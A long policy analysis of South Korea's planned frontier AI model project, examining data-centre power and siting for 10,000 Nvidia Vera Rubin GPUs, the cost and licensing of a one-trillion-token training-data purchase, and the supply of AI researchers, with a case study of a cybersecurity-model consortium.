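A more efficient site could use less power. Dell sells a rack for up to 144 Vera Rubin GPUs with a power supply of just over 300 kilowatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, the racks alone would use about 21 megawatts, and cooling, networking, storage and spare capacity would add to that. A site for the whole Korean order would therefore probably need 30 to 50 megawatts.

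A load of 51 megawatts running all year would use about 447 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost 80 billion won at an assumed 180 won per kilowatt-hour, or 2 percent of the chip budget. Finding a site with a large enough grid connection is harder than paying for the electricity, because a new connection may require substations and power lines that take years to build.

The racks also need liquid cooling. Coolant flows through metal plates attached to the GPUs and other hot parts, carries the heat to a distribution unit and eventually releases it through a cooling tower, as 박 described in *슈퍼마이크로, 엔비디아 '베라 루빈' AI 서버 출하* (2026). An older, air-cooled data centre would have to install pipes, pumps and heat exchangers first.

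The ministry has not named a site. The table lists facilities that could plausibly host at least part of the order.

| Site | Published capacity | Planned start | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naver Cloud and Samsung SDS | 1,008 Vera Rubin GPUs each | From the first half of 2027 | 한 |
| LG CNS, Cheonan | 80 megawatts | First half of 2028 | 한 |
| National AI Computing Centre, Haenam | 40 megawatts, 15,000 AI chips | 2028 | 한 |

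The National AI Computing Centre seems the obvious source of the chips because the state is one of its founders. It is under construction in Haenam, in the far south-west, at a cost of about 2.5 trillion won. Its operator has applied for electricity from KEPCO, the national power company, and Samsung SDS will offer some computing power from its own data centre in 2027 until the building is ready, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*.

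The centre is too small to host the project easily. Its 40 megawatts would provide 2.7 kilowatts for each of its 15,000 planned chips, about half the Japanese allowance. The frontier AI project could use most or all of the centre's power, leaving little for the start-ups, universities and research institutes that the government intends it to serve. The centre is also unlikely to open in time for a project that starts in March 2027.

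Haenam is also a precedent for the schedule. Its operator is a special purpose company owned jointly by public investors and a consortium led by Samsung SDS. The ministry opened the call in September 2025, and the partners founded the company nine months later, in June 2026, even though only this consortium applied. If the frontier AI project opens its call in December 2026 and takes as long, its company would be founded in September 2027.

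LG CNS, the LG group's technology services company, is planning a site in Cheonan large enough for all 139 racks. It intends to test the cooling and power equipment for Vera Rubin in the first half of 2027 and open the site a year later. The site could be convenient if LG AI Research won the call, though LG CNS presumably has other customers in mind too.

Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn plan to sell containers that hold seven Vera Rubin racks each. Nvidia says they cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days on a prepared site. The Korean order would need 20 containers. The containers would not speed up the slowest part of the work, which is finding land with tens of megawatts of power and a way to remove the heat.

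More capacity should follow later. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) reported that a national investment plan announced in June 2026 included 18.4 gigawatts of data centres. The project would need well under 1 percent of that, but it would need it in 2027 and could not wait for the whole plan to be completed.

### Whether the chips must be in one place

For the main training run, one site is much better than several. The developer splits the work among thousands of GPUs, each holding a copy or part of the same model, and they have to exchange results after each small step before starting the next. If the connection is too slow, expensive chips sit idle waiting for data. Very fast links connect the 72 GPUs inside a rack, and a slower network connects the racks. Japan's cluster will use Nvidia's Spectrum-X network to connect its racks, according to TechSpot's *Japan's first national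 AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs*.

Training across several sites is possible. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its first Gemini model in more than one data centre. But this takes special software and very good connections between the sites, and a new Korean team would have to master both on top of its other work. The team could still test ideas on small models, filter data or evaluate finished versions at other sites without much loss.

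The way the chips are bought therefore affects whether concentrating them on one developer would work. In 2026 the ministry divided its Vera Rubin chips equally between two cloud companies, and each cluster will have only a tenth of the GPUs planned for the frontier AI project. If the ministry divided the next 10,000 in the same way, one developer could own or control all of them and still be unable to use them efficiently for a single model. Requiring one connected cluster would prevent this but would also exclude most existing Korean data centres.

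### The chips the state already has

The developer will probably have to start on older chips. 장 reported in September that the government planned to use 7,000 GPUs it had already secured, then 8,000 rented ones, and finally the 10,000 new ones. The developer could then start in March even if the Vera Rubin racks came at the end of the year. It could prepare data and run smaller experiments on the first chips, then begin the main training run on the new ones.

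The 7,000 would be about 31 percent of the 22,704 GPUs the state secured through the 2025 and 2026 programmes. The 8,000 are harder to identify, but 장's description links them to industry, universities and research institutes, so some may be capacity the state rents for these users. The plan also dates from a month before the ministry described its two AI projects as separate, and part of the older stock may now go to the national foundation model project instead.

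The government has already committed computing power to that project. Kan and colleagues found that in the first round, it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. The two finalists will also need the GPUs promised to them for 2027. The public chatbot programme will have its own supply. Its budget of 250 billion won is enough to rent about 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to 서.

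Moving the 7,000 chips to the frontier AI project would thus leave some other users worse off. The ministry's budget for expanding its GPU supply grows from 2.08 trillion to 3.85 trillion won in 2027, but the larger sum is for the new model. Start-ups and universities might therefore have access to fewer chips despite record spending, at least until the Haenam centre opens. The ministry could limit the damage by lending the project the older chips for a fixed period and taking them back when the Vera Rubin racks are running.

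### The role of Korean-made chips

The published plan does not include using Korean AI processors to train the frontier model. Korean companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI make neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips specialised for AI calculations. These companies have concentrated on inference, or running finished models, which is easier to move to a new type of chip than a large training run.

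The government supports Korean AI chips separately. It proposed 90 billion won for projects that would give them a record of use with customers (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.6조…AI 9.4조원 '84.3% 증액'*). That is 2.3 percent of the sum for Vera Rubin-class GPUs. The Haenam centre will also include NPUs among its 15,000 chips and have an area where Korean designers can test prototypes. Critics had already complained that state AI spending in the 2026 budget went mainly to foreign GPU makers and a few large companies.

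The best opportunity for Korean NPUs may come after training. If public bodies and companies use the new model widely, running it will require many chips for years. The developer could adapt the model to Korean hardware, and the ministry could make this a condition of its investment. The ministry would have to weigh the benefit to chip designers against the risk of a slower or more expensive service.

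Korean firms will supply an essential part of the Nvidia machines. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4, a fast type of memory that SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics make. The 10,000 GPUs would contain 80,000 stacks, so part of what the state spends on American processors could return to Korean memory companies.

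## Where the training data would come from

The state plans to spend 800 billion won (about $590 million) on roughly one trillion tokens of data, or 17 percent of its planned spending on the frontier AI project. That is about 27 times the ministry's 2026 data budget of 30 billion won, according to 한 (2026), in *정부, 독자 AI에 5조6천억원 쏟는다…GPU 1만장 확충해 '프론티어' 도전*. Spending on chips less than doubles over the same period. 김 gives no separate figure for data in the final budget, so the September amount may have changed slightly.

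### What 0.8 won per token can buy

The budget works out to 0.8 won per token, or about $590 per million tokens. At this rate, a book of 150,000 tokens would cost 120,000 won, several times the usual shop price, and the full trillion tokens would equal 6.7 million such books. A publisher could reasonably charge more than the shop price, because buying a copy does not include permission to train a model on it.

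Web text costs much less per token than the budget's average because software collects it automatically and the developer pays mainly for storage and for removing spam and duplicates. Material that experts write to order costs far more. If a specialist earns 50,000 won for a difficult problem with a worked solution of 2,000 tokens, each token costs 25 won.

The state's purchases can be even more expensive per token. The ministry is buying training data for the teams in the national foundation model project to share, and in August 2026 it published draft terms for a second round of purchases. The terms offer 4.35 billion won for at least 4,350 hours of recorded lectures, as 강 reported in *독자 AI 모델에 87억 규모 '교재' 투입…문제·전공책에 강의영상까지* (2026). That is at most one million won per hour, or about 67 won per token if an hour of speech gives 15,000 tokens of text. Counting only text tokens undervalues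 the lectures a little, because a model that can process images also learns from the diagrams and equations on screen.

| Type of data | Price used | Won per token | Tokens for 800 billion won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average in the budget | 800 billion won for one trillion tokens | 0.8 | 1 trillion |
| Books at shop prices | 20,000 won for 150,000 tokens | 0.13 | 6 trillion |
| Expert-written problems | 50,000 won for 2,000 tokens | 25 | 32 billion |
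| Recorded lectures | 1 million won for 15,000 tokens | 67 | 12 billion |

Only the budget average and the hourly price of lectures come from government plans. The other prices and the token counts are assumptions, but the differences are so large that moderate errors would matter little. The ministry cannot buy a trillion tokens of expert-written problems for 800 billion won, and it would overpay if it spent the whole sum on ordinary web pages. The six trillion tokens of books in the table would require 40 million different books, almost certainly more than Korean publishers have to sell.

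The ministry therefore probably has a mixture of cheap and expensive text in mind. If 990 billion tokens cost 0.1 won each, they would take 99 billion won of the budget. The remaining 701 billion won, most of the budget, could buy another 10 billion tokens at about 70 won each, roughly the price of the lectures.

Some of the expensive data could be records of people or programs doing tasks. A record of a programmer fixing a bug, for example, would contain each command, the computer's response and the final fix. A model learns from such records how to do tasks that take many steps. The developer can pay people to make these records, or it can run an existing model on the same task many times and keep the attempts that pass an automatic test. The second method mainly uses chip time, so its cost might not appear in the data budget.

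The 800 billion won may also have to cover cleaning, checking and storing the data, because the budget item is for strengthening "data competitiveness". In that case, suppliers would receive less than 0.8 won per token on average.

### The data the state has already paid for

The ministry already has a larger collection than the one it plans to buy. On 27 August 2026 it released 29 datasets with about 1.56 trillion tokens, according to *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모* (최, 2026). The five original teams of the national foundation model project had assembled them with state money during the first stage. Korean companies, researchers and students can download them free from AI Hub, a state website for training data.

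| Team | Data assembled in the first stage |
| --- | --- |
| Naver Cloud | 2.34 million public videos, 520,000 broadcast videos, 15.5 million texts based on the clips, 12 million spoken questions and answers |
| Upstage | One trillion tokens for pre-training, 500,000 items for later training |
| SK Telecom | Multi-step reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law; speech and images; about 10,000 items for safety tests |
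| NC AI | Seven datasets using sources such as manufacturing documents and recorded calls to public offices |
| LG AI Research | Images and other data from Korean homes, for robots and similar machines |

Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model is trained on general text. The developer then uses smaller, more carefully prepared datasets to teach the model to answer questions or follow instructions.

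Upstage's trillion tokens would be about 64 percent of the total if all of them passed the checks before release. Naver Cloud supplied about 30 million of the 35 million items. A video clip and a long document each count as one item, so the number of items is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them.

The new purchase is hard to justify by its size alone. Upstage assembled as many tokens in one stage of a competition that the ministry now considers too small for frontier work. Even if the 29 datasets had cost as much as the ministry's entire data budget for 2026, they would have averaged 0.02 won per token, about a fortieth of the price in the new budget. The higher price makes sense only if the data is much better, but the ministry has not published a definition of "high-quality".

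The purchased trillion tokens would probably be only part of the training set. One of five competing teams gathered that much with limited support, so a developer with ten times as many chips should be able to use considerably more. It would have to find most of its general text itself, probably on the web and in existing open datasets. It could save the purchased material for subjects that the free text covers poorly.

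*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University recommended that the government consider upgrading existing models and avoid duplicate spending on datasets. Such duplication could occur if a supplier gathered web text similar to that in the open collection, cleaned it and sold it to the new project as fresh material. The ministry could prevent this fairly easily by comparing samples with the 29 datasets before paying. Software can break documents into short runs of words and look for runs that occur in both the samples and the datasets. Developers do this anyway, since duplicates waste training time.

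Licensing could also mean paying twice for the same data, though less visibly. The ministry is buying the lectures and other shared data for the teams in the older competition. If the contracts allow only those teams to use the data, a developer from outside the competition would need a new licence for the same lecture or book. The ministry has said that technology, people and other results of the older project should benefit the new one, as 이 reported, but it has not said whether the data licences will carry over.

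### How much Korean data is for sale

For the first round of shared data, in March 2026, the ministry budgeted 1.35 billion won for questions from professional qualification exams and one billion won each for difficult reasoning problems, books on science and engineering, and other specialist books. The second round had the same total budget, for a combined 8.7 billion won. According to 강, the data is meant to supply specialist knowledge, including law and medicine, that developers cannot easily get from general web text.

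The new budget of 800 billion won is 92 times as large as the two earlier rounds combined, so spending it in one year would require the ministry or the developer to buy as much data every four days as was bought in both rounds. At 0.8 won per token, the billion won for science and engineering books would cover about 8,300 books of 150,000 tokens. Buying books on this scale is manageable, but becomes harder as the buyer runs out of large publishers and has to negotiate with many small ones. A buyer under pressure to spend the budget by December may also accept poor material or high prices.

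One disadvantage of training on exam questions is that evaluators often use them to test models, and a model that has seen the same questions in training can score well without being able to solve new ones. The developer would have to keep the purchased questions separate from the tests, and the evaluators would need to know what was in the training data. This matters because the ministry will have to show the public that the project has succeeded.

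Broadcasters are a second large source, and Naver Cloud's 520,000 videos show that a team can obtain a lot of material from them. News programmes, interviews and documentaries contain spoken Korean that is rare in books. But turning them into training text requires accurate transcripts, and many programmes include music, photographs or foreign footage that the broadcaster does not own.

Public offices hold laws, court decisions, technical reports and records of contact with citizens. NC AI has used recorded calls to public offices, and SK Telecom has used Korean law for its safety tests. Such material is useful for a model that public bodies are supposed to adopt. The state can provide much of it without paying a publisher, although it has to convert old files and remove personal details.

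South Korea's most distinctive data may be inside companies. Ko Byung-chul, a computer engineering professor at Keimyung University, told 김 that the country should use its knowledge of manufacturing semiconductors, cars, ships and batteries to compete in AI. Ko also called for standard contracts and a security system so that small and medium-sized firms can share operational data without revealing trade secrets.

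Standard contracts would lower the cost of negotiating, but they may not overcome rivalry. If an LG company led the project, Samsung Electronics could hesitate to supply records from its chip factories, and LG would probably hesitate if Samsung were in charge. The companies could instead keep the records on their own machines and adapt the finished model there. That would protect their secrets and still make the model useful to them, but the shared model would not learn from the records.

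Portals and telecoms companies have large amounts of informal Korean, such as blog posts, comments and customer service calls. If one of these companies belongs to the winning group, the developer might get some of its data. A group without a portal would have to buy such material from a competitor. Users wrote or spoke it for other purposes, so the company that stores it may not be free to sell it. The choice of developer could therefore affect which Korean data is available for training.

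### Making Korean text go further

A Korean model can learn much of its mathematics, programming and chemistry from text in other languages. If it is trained on an English chemistry textbook and enough ordinary text in both languages, it can often answer chemistry questions in Korean, which developers call transfer. Transfer works less well for Korean law, local history or polite forms of speech, which English text rarely covers. The ministry would therefore get more for its money by buying Korean material on these subjects than by paying for Korean versions of knowledge freely available in English.

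The developer can also train the model on the same text more than once. Four passes over 100 billion tokens of good Korean text would provide 400 billion tokens of training, the same amount as one pass over 400 billion tokens of new text. The benefit falls with each pass, because the model has already learned most of what it can from the text and starts to memorise the exact wording. Repetition suits carefully edited books better than web pages, where it also reinforces errors.

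Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training another model. A developer can use a model to translate English problems into Korean, rewrite a dense article in simpler language, or write questions and answers based on a textbook chapter. Naver Cloud's collection has about five texts for every video, which illustrates how much new material a team can derive from one source. But the model can pass on its mistakes and awkward translations, so the method works best when a program or a person can check the result. Checking whether a paragraph sounds natural in Korean is much harder than checking the answer to an equation.

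Synthetic data also complicates the aim of building an independent Korean model. If the developer generates training text with a foreign model, the Korean model reproduces some of that model's tendencies, and the foreign company's terms of use may forbid using its output this way. The developer could instead use an existing Korean model from LG AI Research, SK Telecom or Upstage, which gives it a practical reason to cooperate with the older project.

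The way a model divides text into tokens affects how much computation it needs and how well it performs. Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text using a fixed list of words and parts of words. If the list contains few Korean entries, the tokenizer cuts Korean words into many small pieces, so the model needs more calculations to read or write the same sentence and can process less text at once. Adding Korean entries reduces this problem, though it may leave less room for other languages or make the model slightly larger.

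One trillion tokens is an imprecise target because the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. If one tokenizer splits Korean into 1.5 times as many tokens as another, a trillion tokens from the first contain a third less text. A supplier paid per token would benefit from using the tokenizer that produces more tokens. The ministry could specify the tokenizer in its contracts, or pay by the character for text and by the hour for recordings.

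The best way to check the quality of data is to run a small experiment before making a large purchase. The developer trains two small models with the same settings and number of tokens, but for one of them replaces part of the ordinary text with a sample of the data on offer. If that model does better on tests that were in neither model's training data, the sample contains something useful. The result may not hold exactly for a much larger model, but it gives the developer more information than a token count.

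### Copyright and personal data

When the ministry buys data for the older competition, it requires suppliers to obtain the rights needed for AI training, including copyright and the rights of people who appear in recordings. 강 interprets this as a preference for specialist data that teams can use lawfully, rather than material collected from the internet.

Clearing the rights can be complicated even when the supplier is willing. A publisher may have permission to print a book but not to license it for training, so the author has to agree too. Rights in a recorded lecture may belong to the lecturer, the company that filmed it and the owners of pictures on the slides. Older contracts are unlikely to mention AI training. The supplier has to contact all the rights holders or leave their material out, and part of the high price of licensed data pays for this work.

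The rule moves the legal work to the supplier, but the developer still carries a risk. If a supplier turns out not to have had the rights to a file, the developer can delete the file but cannot easily remove what the model has learned from it. The developer might have to retrain the model or pay the owner. A contract can make the supplier responsible for these costs, though a small supplier may be unable to pay them.

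Licences for the purchased data would not settle the legal status of the web text that the developer gathers itself. If lawmakers or courts required payment for that text, the developer could face claims over a large part of its training set even after spending 800 billion won on licensed material. The ministry would need a rule for both kinds of data.

A call to a public office can include personal data such as a name, an address, a medical condition or a complaint about a neighbour. Removing the name may not be enough, because the voice and the other details can still identify the caller. A model can also memorise rare passages and repeat them to a user. The developer therefore has to remove personal details before training and test afterwards whether the model reveals any that remain.

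Before the state released the 29 datasets, the National Information Society Agency and the Telecommunications Technology Association, which handle the data for the ministry, examined their quality and looked for personal information and harmful content, according to 최. They also removed data whose licences did not allow release. The same checks would be possible for the new purchase, but the most valuable material, such as company records or conversations with experts, often needs the most careful human review.

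### Who would own the data and who could use it

The older competition required each team, as a condition of taking part, to give the state everything it had obtained with its budget for building and processing data. The ministry received the data after the first evaluation and plans to check and open the data from the second stage too. The rule does not cover data the companies bought with their own money.

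The frontier AI project has no published rule of this kind. The change from grants to equity makes such a rule more necessary. A shareholder does not own a company's datasets, so if the developer buys data with the state's capital, other firms will have no right to use it unless a contract grants it. If the ministry buys the data itself, it can lend it to both the developer and others, as long as the licences permit this.

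The case for concentrating data on one developer is weaker than the case for concentrating chips, because two teams can train on copies of the same book but cannot both use the same GPU at full capacity at the same time. Sharing the data would therefore not slow the main project, and it would let the two finalists of the older competition, and firms that build smaller models, benefit from an expensive public purchase.

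However, suppliers will probably charge more if many companies can use their material. If a licence for all Korean developers cost 50 percent more than a licence for one, the same 800 billion won would buy a third less data. The wider licence would still cost the country less than separate licences if two or more developers needed the same material. Open publication would cost even more, because anyone could copy the text and the supplier might find no further buyers.

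Private investors may object for another reason. They would be putting trillions of won into the developer, and exclusive data could be one of its few advantages over rivals that use free Chinese models. The ministry could offer to delay other Korean firms' access until a year or so after the developer receives the data. This would preserve a short lead for the developer, but its competitors would be working with older material.

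The licence terms would matter most if the project failed. A licence in the company's name might end with the company or need the supplier's consent to transfer, and the state might have to buy the same data again for a successor. If the state held the licence, it could pass the data to another team. The ministry could settle this in the December call by stating which data the developer must hand over, when, and who may use it. Applicants could then budget for wider licences.

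## Where the researchers would come from

The ministry has set aside 25 billion won (about $19 million) for AI talent, or half a percent of its planned spending on the frontier AI project. The chip budget is 154 times as large, and the data budget is 32 times as large. At the ministry's price per GPU, 25 billion won would buy 65, slightly fewer than one rack holds.

Apart from this sum, the staffing plan is mostly intentions. The ministry wants start-ups, large companies, universities and individual researchers to play leading roles, according to the Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网. It has not explained how staff would move from the national foundation model project to the new one. Eom Yeol, head of the ministry's AI policy office, said in November that a few top researchers lead the field and promised to improve conditions for them to work in Korea. Eom said the government and companies were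 still discussing what support to give, according to 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*.

### What the talent budget can pay for

The 25 billion won is for a programme that 서 calls "generative AI frontier talent". The name suggests training or fellowships rather than salaries. The ministry already runs a similarly named programme, along with AI graduate schools and an AI Star Fellowship, according to 최 (2026) in *AI 인재양성 위해 대학·기업 1천여명 한자리에...'2026 대한민국 AI 혁신인재 커넥트' 개최*. So the developer would probably pay its researchers from the capital that the state and private investors put in.

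That capital is large enough for very high salaries. In Korea, AI developers with more than 12 years of experience earned an average of 107 million won in early 2025, and some at large companies earn 200 million won with bonuses, as 서 reported in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진* (2026). American laboratories pay far more. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and The New York Times reported that Meta had offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years. The whole Korean talent budget is less than a tenth of that offer.

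The table shows what a team of 200 would cost at each level of pay. The team size is an assumption based on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of several leading open-weight models, which had roughly 200 people in 2024.

| Level of pay | Per person per year (million won) | 200 people per year (billion won) | Equivalent in GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average for experienced Korean developers | 107 | 21 | 55 |
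| High pay at a large Korean company | 200 | 40 | 104 |
| Average share-based pay at OpenAI | 2,000 | 400 | 1,040 |

Even at OpenAI's average pay, employing the team for a year would cost about as much as a tenth of the chips. Buying 9,000 GPUs instead of 10,000 and spending the savings on researchers could well produce a better model, since an experienced team wastes fewer training runs. The ministry's budget does not seem to allow this, because it commits almost all the money to chips and data in advance. Private investors might be more flexible.

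The government has already struggled to hire AI specialists on public pay. The science ministry set up a unit in July 2026 to build public AI services itself and advertised 26 posts for specialists. It selected 11 people, but four withdrew, so it expects to hire seven. For 23 of the 26 posts, the normal civil-service salary limit is below 100 million won.

A private developer would not have these limits. But under South Korean law, the government can designate a company as a public institution if the state owns at least half of it, or owns at least 30 percent and effectively controls it. Designated institutions have to follow government guidelines on pay. If the state ended up with half the developer's shares, the government would need to rule out designation early, or the company could find it as hard to hire as the ministry did.

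### How many people could do the work

Training a frontier model requires people who can keep thousands of GPUs working together, choose the data mixture, notice when a run is going wrong, and turn the resulting model into a useful assistant. Few programmers have done this work on a large scale.

Technical reports, the papers in which developers describe their models, give a rough idea of team sizes because they usually list everyone who contributed.

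| Developer | Model and date of report | People listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upstage | SOLAR 10.7B, December 2023 | 18 |
| LG AI Research | EXAONE 4.0, July 2025 | About 40 |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA X, April 2024 | More than 300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | About 200 |
| Meta | Llama 3, July 2024 | More than 500 |

The lists are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek's includes data labellers and business and legal staff, and Naver's is so long that it probably covers much of the wider organisation. LG's short list begins with Bae Kyung-hoon, who ran LG AI Research before becoming science minister. The SOLAR report is old and describes a small model, so Upstage's team has almost certainly grown since.

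If SK Telecom and Upstage each have 40 to 80 model builders and Naver has 100 to 200, these companies and LG AI Research together have between 220 and 400. Kakao, KT, NC AI, Motif and a few university groups might add about 100 more. This is a guess, but it suggests Korea has enough people for one team of DeepSeek's size and probably not for two or three.

Such a team would take a large share of South Korea's experienced AI researchers. Like a chip, and unlike a dataset, a researcher cannot be used full time by two developers at once. If the frontier AI project hired 200 of perhaps 400 experienced people, other Korean companies would have to share the remaining 200, who might not include the best.

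Most of the likely recruits are also busy. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still committed to the national foundation model project, and Naver and LG are building a cybersecurity model until July. A developer that wanted a full team in March 2027 would have to take people from projects the same ministry is funding.

DeepSeek's experience gives some reason for optimism about recruiting at home. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, traced more than 200 authors of DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that it hires many recent graduates. But China has far more recent graduates to recruit than South Korea does.

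### Researchers leaving and returning

The Bank of Korea estimated that about 57,000 AI specialists worked in South Korea in 2024, while 11,000 worked abroad, more than half of them in the United States. Most of these people apply AI in some field and have never trained a large model. Pay helps explain why specialists leave. AI skills raised a worker's wage by about 6 percent in Korea, compared with 25 percent in the United States.

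More AI specialists are leaving South Korea than arriving. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry put the net loss in 2024 at 0.36 for every 10,000 LinkedIn members, which ranked Korea 35th of 38 rich countries. The figure could exaggerate the loss, because LinkedIn is less popular in Korea than in the United States and Koreans may join it because they want to work abroad. It also gives equal weight to a junior developer and the head of a training team, whose departure would hurt the frontier AI project much more.

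Some leading researchers have returned to South Korea. Sung Kim left a professorship in Hong Kong to lead AI research at Naver and later co-founded Upstage with two Naver colleagues. Honglak Lee, the chief scientist of LG AI Research, previously worked at Google. Researchers like them bring methods that foreign laboratories no longer publish, so the developer might gain more from ten of them than from a hundred new trainees.

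The 10,000 chips could be a strong attraction for researchers who want to train large models, since they need a large cluster. But the new chips will probably not arrive before late 2027, and a researcher in California would have to give up valuable shares to join a company that does not exist yet or whose ownership is about to change. The developer would have a better chance of recruiting them if it could offer its own shares and a contract that lasts beyond the first model.

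### Moving researchers into one team

A new special purpose company could hire everyone directly. One manager could then assign the work, and all the researchers would benefit if the company succeeded. Under Korean law, though, the founders normally could not transfer their employees to the new company without each person's consent. A researcher with a secure job at LG or SK Telecom would want to know what happens if the project ends after one model. Some young men also do research at an approved company in place of ordinary military service, and the rules limit when they can change employers.

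Non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a rival for some time after leaving, are a smaller obstacle than they appear. Korean courts enforce them only if they are reasonable, weighing factors such as how long they last and whether the employer paid for the promise. Founders could waive the clauses for their own staff. A rival outside the group has no reason to, and could sue over trade secrets even if its non-compete clause failed.

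LG's battery business accused SK Innovation of hiring dozens of its employees to obtain trade secrets, and in 2021 SK agreed to pay 2 trillion won to settle. LG and SK now both have teams among the last three in the national foundation model project. Their lawyers are unlikely to let engineers move into a joint company without detailed rules on what they may take with them.

Secondment avoids some of these difficulties. The researcher works for the project for a year or two but remains employed by the original firm and can return to it. Recruitment is faster because nobody has to resign. But the original employer usually still decides on promotion, so a seconded researcher has a reason to protect its interests. The researcher will also take home knowledge of any better training methods the team discovers, even if a contract assigns the patents and code to the project.

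Secondment also lets companies choose whom to send. A firm still selling its own models will want to keep its best people and offer the project those it can spare. The ministry or the developer could ask for named individuals and make part of the firm's stake depend on their staying. That would help only if the firm valued the stake more than the work those people would otherwise do for it.

In a consortium, researchers can stay at their own firms. This arrangement is the easiest to agree on but the least likely to produce a single team. It works well for tasks with clear boundaries, such as preparing medical data or testing a finished model. The main training run is harder to divide, because a change in the data or software can affect everything else. Engineers also often need to find the cause of a failure within hours, which would be difficult if their companies hid their code from each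 other.

### How rivals divided the work on a cybersecurity model

A smaller contest in August 2026 showed which of these arrangements Korean companies choose when they have to decide quickly. The ministry offered a single consortium 256 Nvidia B200 GPUs for ten months to build an AI model for cybersecurity. Two weeks before the deadline, LG CNS was preparing a bid with LG AI Research and the telecoms company LG Uplus, and expected to face Naver Cloud and SK Telecom, according to *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장⋯SKT·네이버클라우드와 3파전?* (최, 2026).

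최 (2026) reported in *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'* that the LG companies joined Naver Cloud's bid and SK Telecom brought in Upstage on 26 August, the last day for applications. 박 (2026) reported in *네이버·LG vs SKT·업스테이지…보안 특화 AI 경쟁 본격화* that each side now had two different foundation models. SK Telecom and Upstage became partners while still competing to eliminate each other from the national foundation model project.

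The ministry chose Naver Cloud's consortium on 3 September, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). The evaluators praised the size of the alliance, which includes companies, universities and research institutes. But a security company in the group said in 김's *보안 특화모델 참여 보안기업들 "역할 아직 분배 안해"* (2026) that the members had not yet divided up the detailed work. Applicants for the frontier AI project may also form alliances before doing much of the planning if its evaluators reward long lists of partners too.

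In an interview a week later with 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*, Naver Cloud said that Naver and LG AI Research lead the training, but each works on its own model.

| | Naver Cloud | LG AI Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model family | HyperCLOVA X | EXAONE |
| Main task | Defence | Attack |
| Method | Trains a new model from scratch | Continues training an existing model |
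| Own GPUs for training | 4,000 | 256 |

LG's model looks for weaknesses and plans attacks, and Naver's tries to detect and block them. The companies repeat this so that both models improve. Security companies and universities help with the later stages of training and building agents, and universities and the Financial Security Institute also test the results. The consortium has 33 members, and the two developers each aim for a final model of about 700 billion parameters, as 박 reported in *네이버-LG, 18일 보안 특화 AI 개발 착수…“세계 1위 도전”* (2026).

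This suits a security project, where an attacker and a defender can practise against each other. It also let Naver and LG cooperate without merging their teams or giving up their own models. The losing bidders had planned a similar arrangement. SK Telecom would have led the project and built models with Upstage, each starting from its own model family, while nine security companies supplied data and tested the results, according to 서 (2026), in *SKT·업스테이지, '사이버 보안 특화 AI' 개발 맞손…보안 9개사 참여*.

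If a consortium ran the frontier AI project this way, it would again divide the chips and researchers between two models, which the ministry wants to avoid. The ministry had little power to demand more in August, since its 256 GPUs were only about 6 percent of the total that Naver, LG and the state were contributing. With 10,000 GPUs to offer, it will have much more power. It could require a single model, shared code and one technical leader, though some firms might then not apply.

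The consortium found a way to share expertise without moving anyone. Its security specialists will record how they investigate attacks, including failed attempts and corrections, and the developers will train the models on these records. Sung Nak-ho, who leads AI technology at Naver Cloud, said a model first needs examples of how people solve complex problems. The frontier AI project could collect similar records from doctors, engineers and lawyers while they stay in their jobs, but these records could not replace the people who run the training.

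### Students and basic research

Kim Kee-eung, head of the National AI Research Lab and a professor at KAIST, a leading science university, worries that the government will spend too little on fundamental technology even as the AI budget grows. Kim accepts that catching up matters but asked the government to pay attention to students and young researchers "preparing for the future", as 김 reported. In a 2 November column, Kim had argued that talent gathers where research deepens.

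A large developer could weaken universities by hiring away their researchers. If it recruits professors, doctoral students lose their supervisors, and if it recruits students before they finish, fewer people remain to teach the next group. Researchers who stay may also choose topics that help the project, such as making known training methods cheaper, because money and jobs are easier to find there. Korean research would then shift toward improving today's methods and away from looking for ones that might replace them.

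The government's other proposed spending on education would answer only part of Kim's concern. The 2027 budget proposal included more universities specialising in AI and new graduate schools, run with industry, for applying AI in other fields. These would train more people, but mainly to use AI in industry, and a place on a course does not give a young researcher the time or money to pursue an uncertain idea. They will also do little for the first model, since a doctoral student who starts in March 2027 is unlikely to finish before 2031.

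Training people does not ensure that they stay, either. India ranks second in the world for how fast it develops AI specialists but third for how many it loses, according to LinkedIn data in 유진's *인도는 AI 인재 키워서 뺏기고, 중동은 돈으로 샀다…"韓, ‘인재 수출국’ 전락"* (2026). The article warns that rigid pay and research culture could turn Korea into an exporter of talent too. Ko Byung-chul, the Keimyung University professor, suggested easing the shortage sooner by having retired AI experts advise universities and small companies while new specialists are in training. This could relieve some pressure on teaching, although few people of retirement age have trained a large language model.

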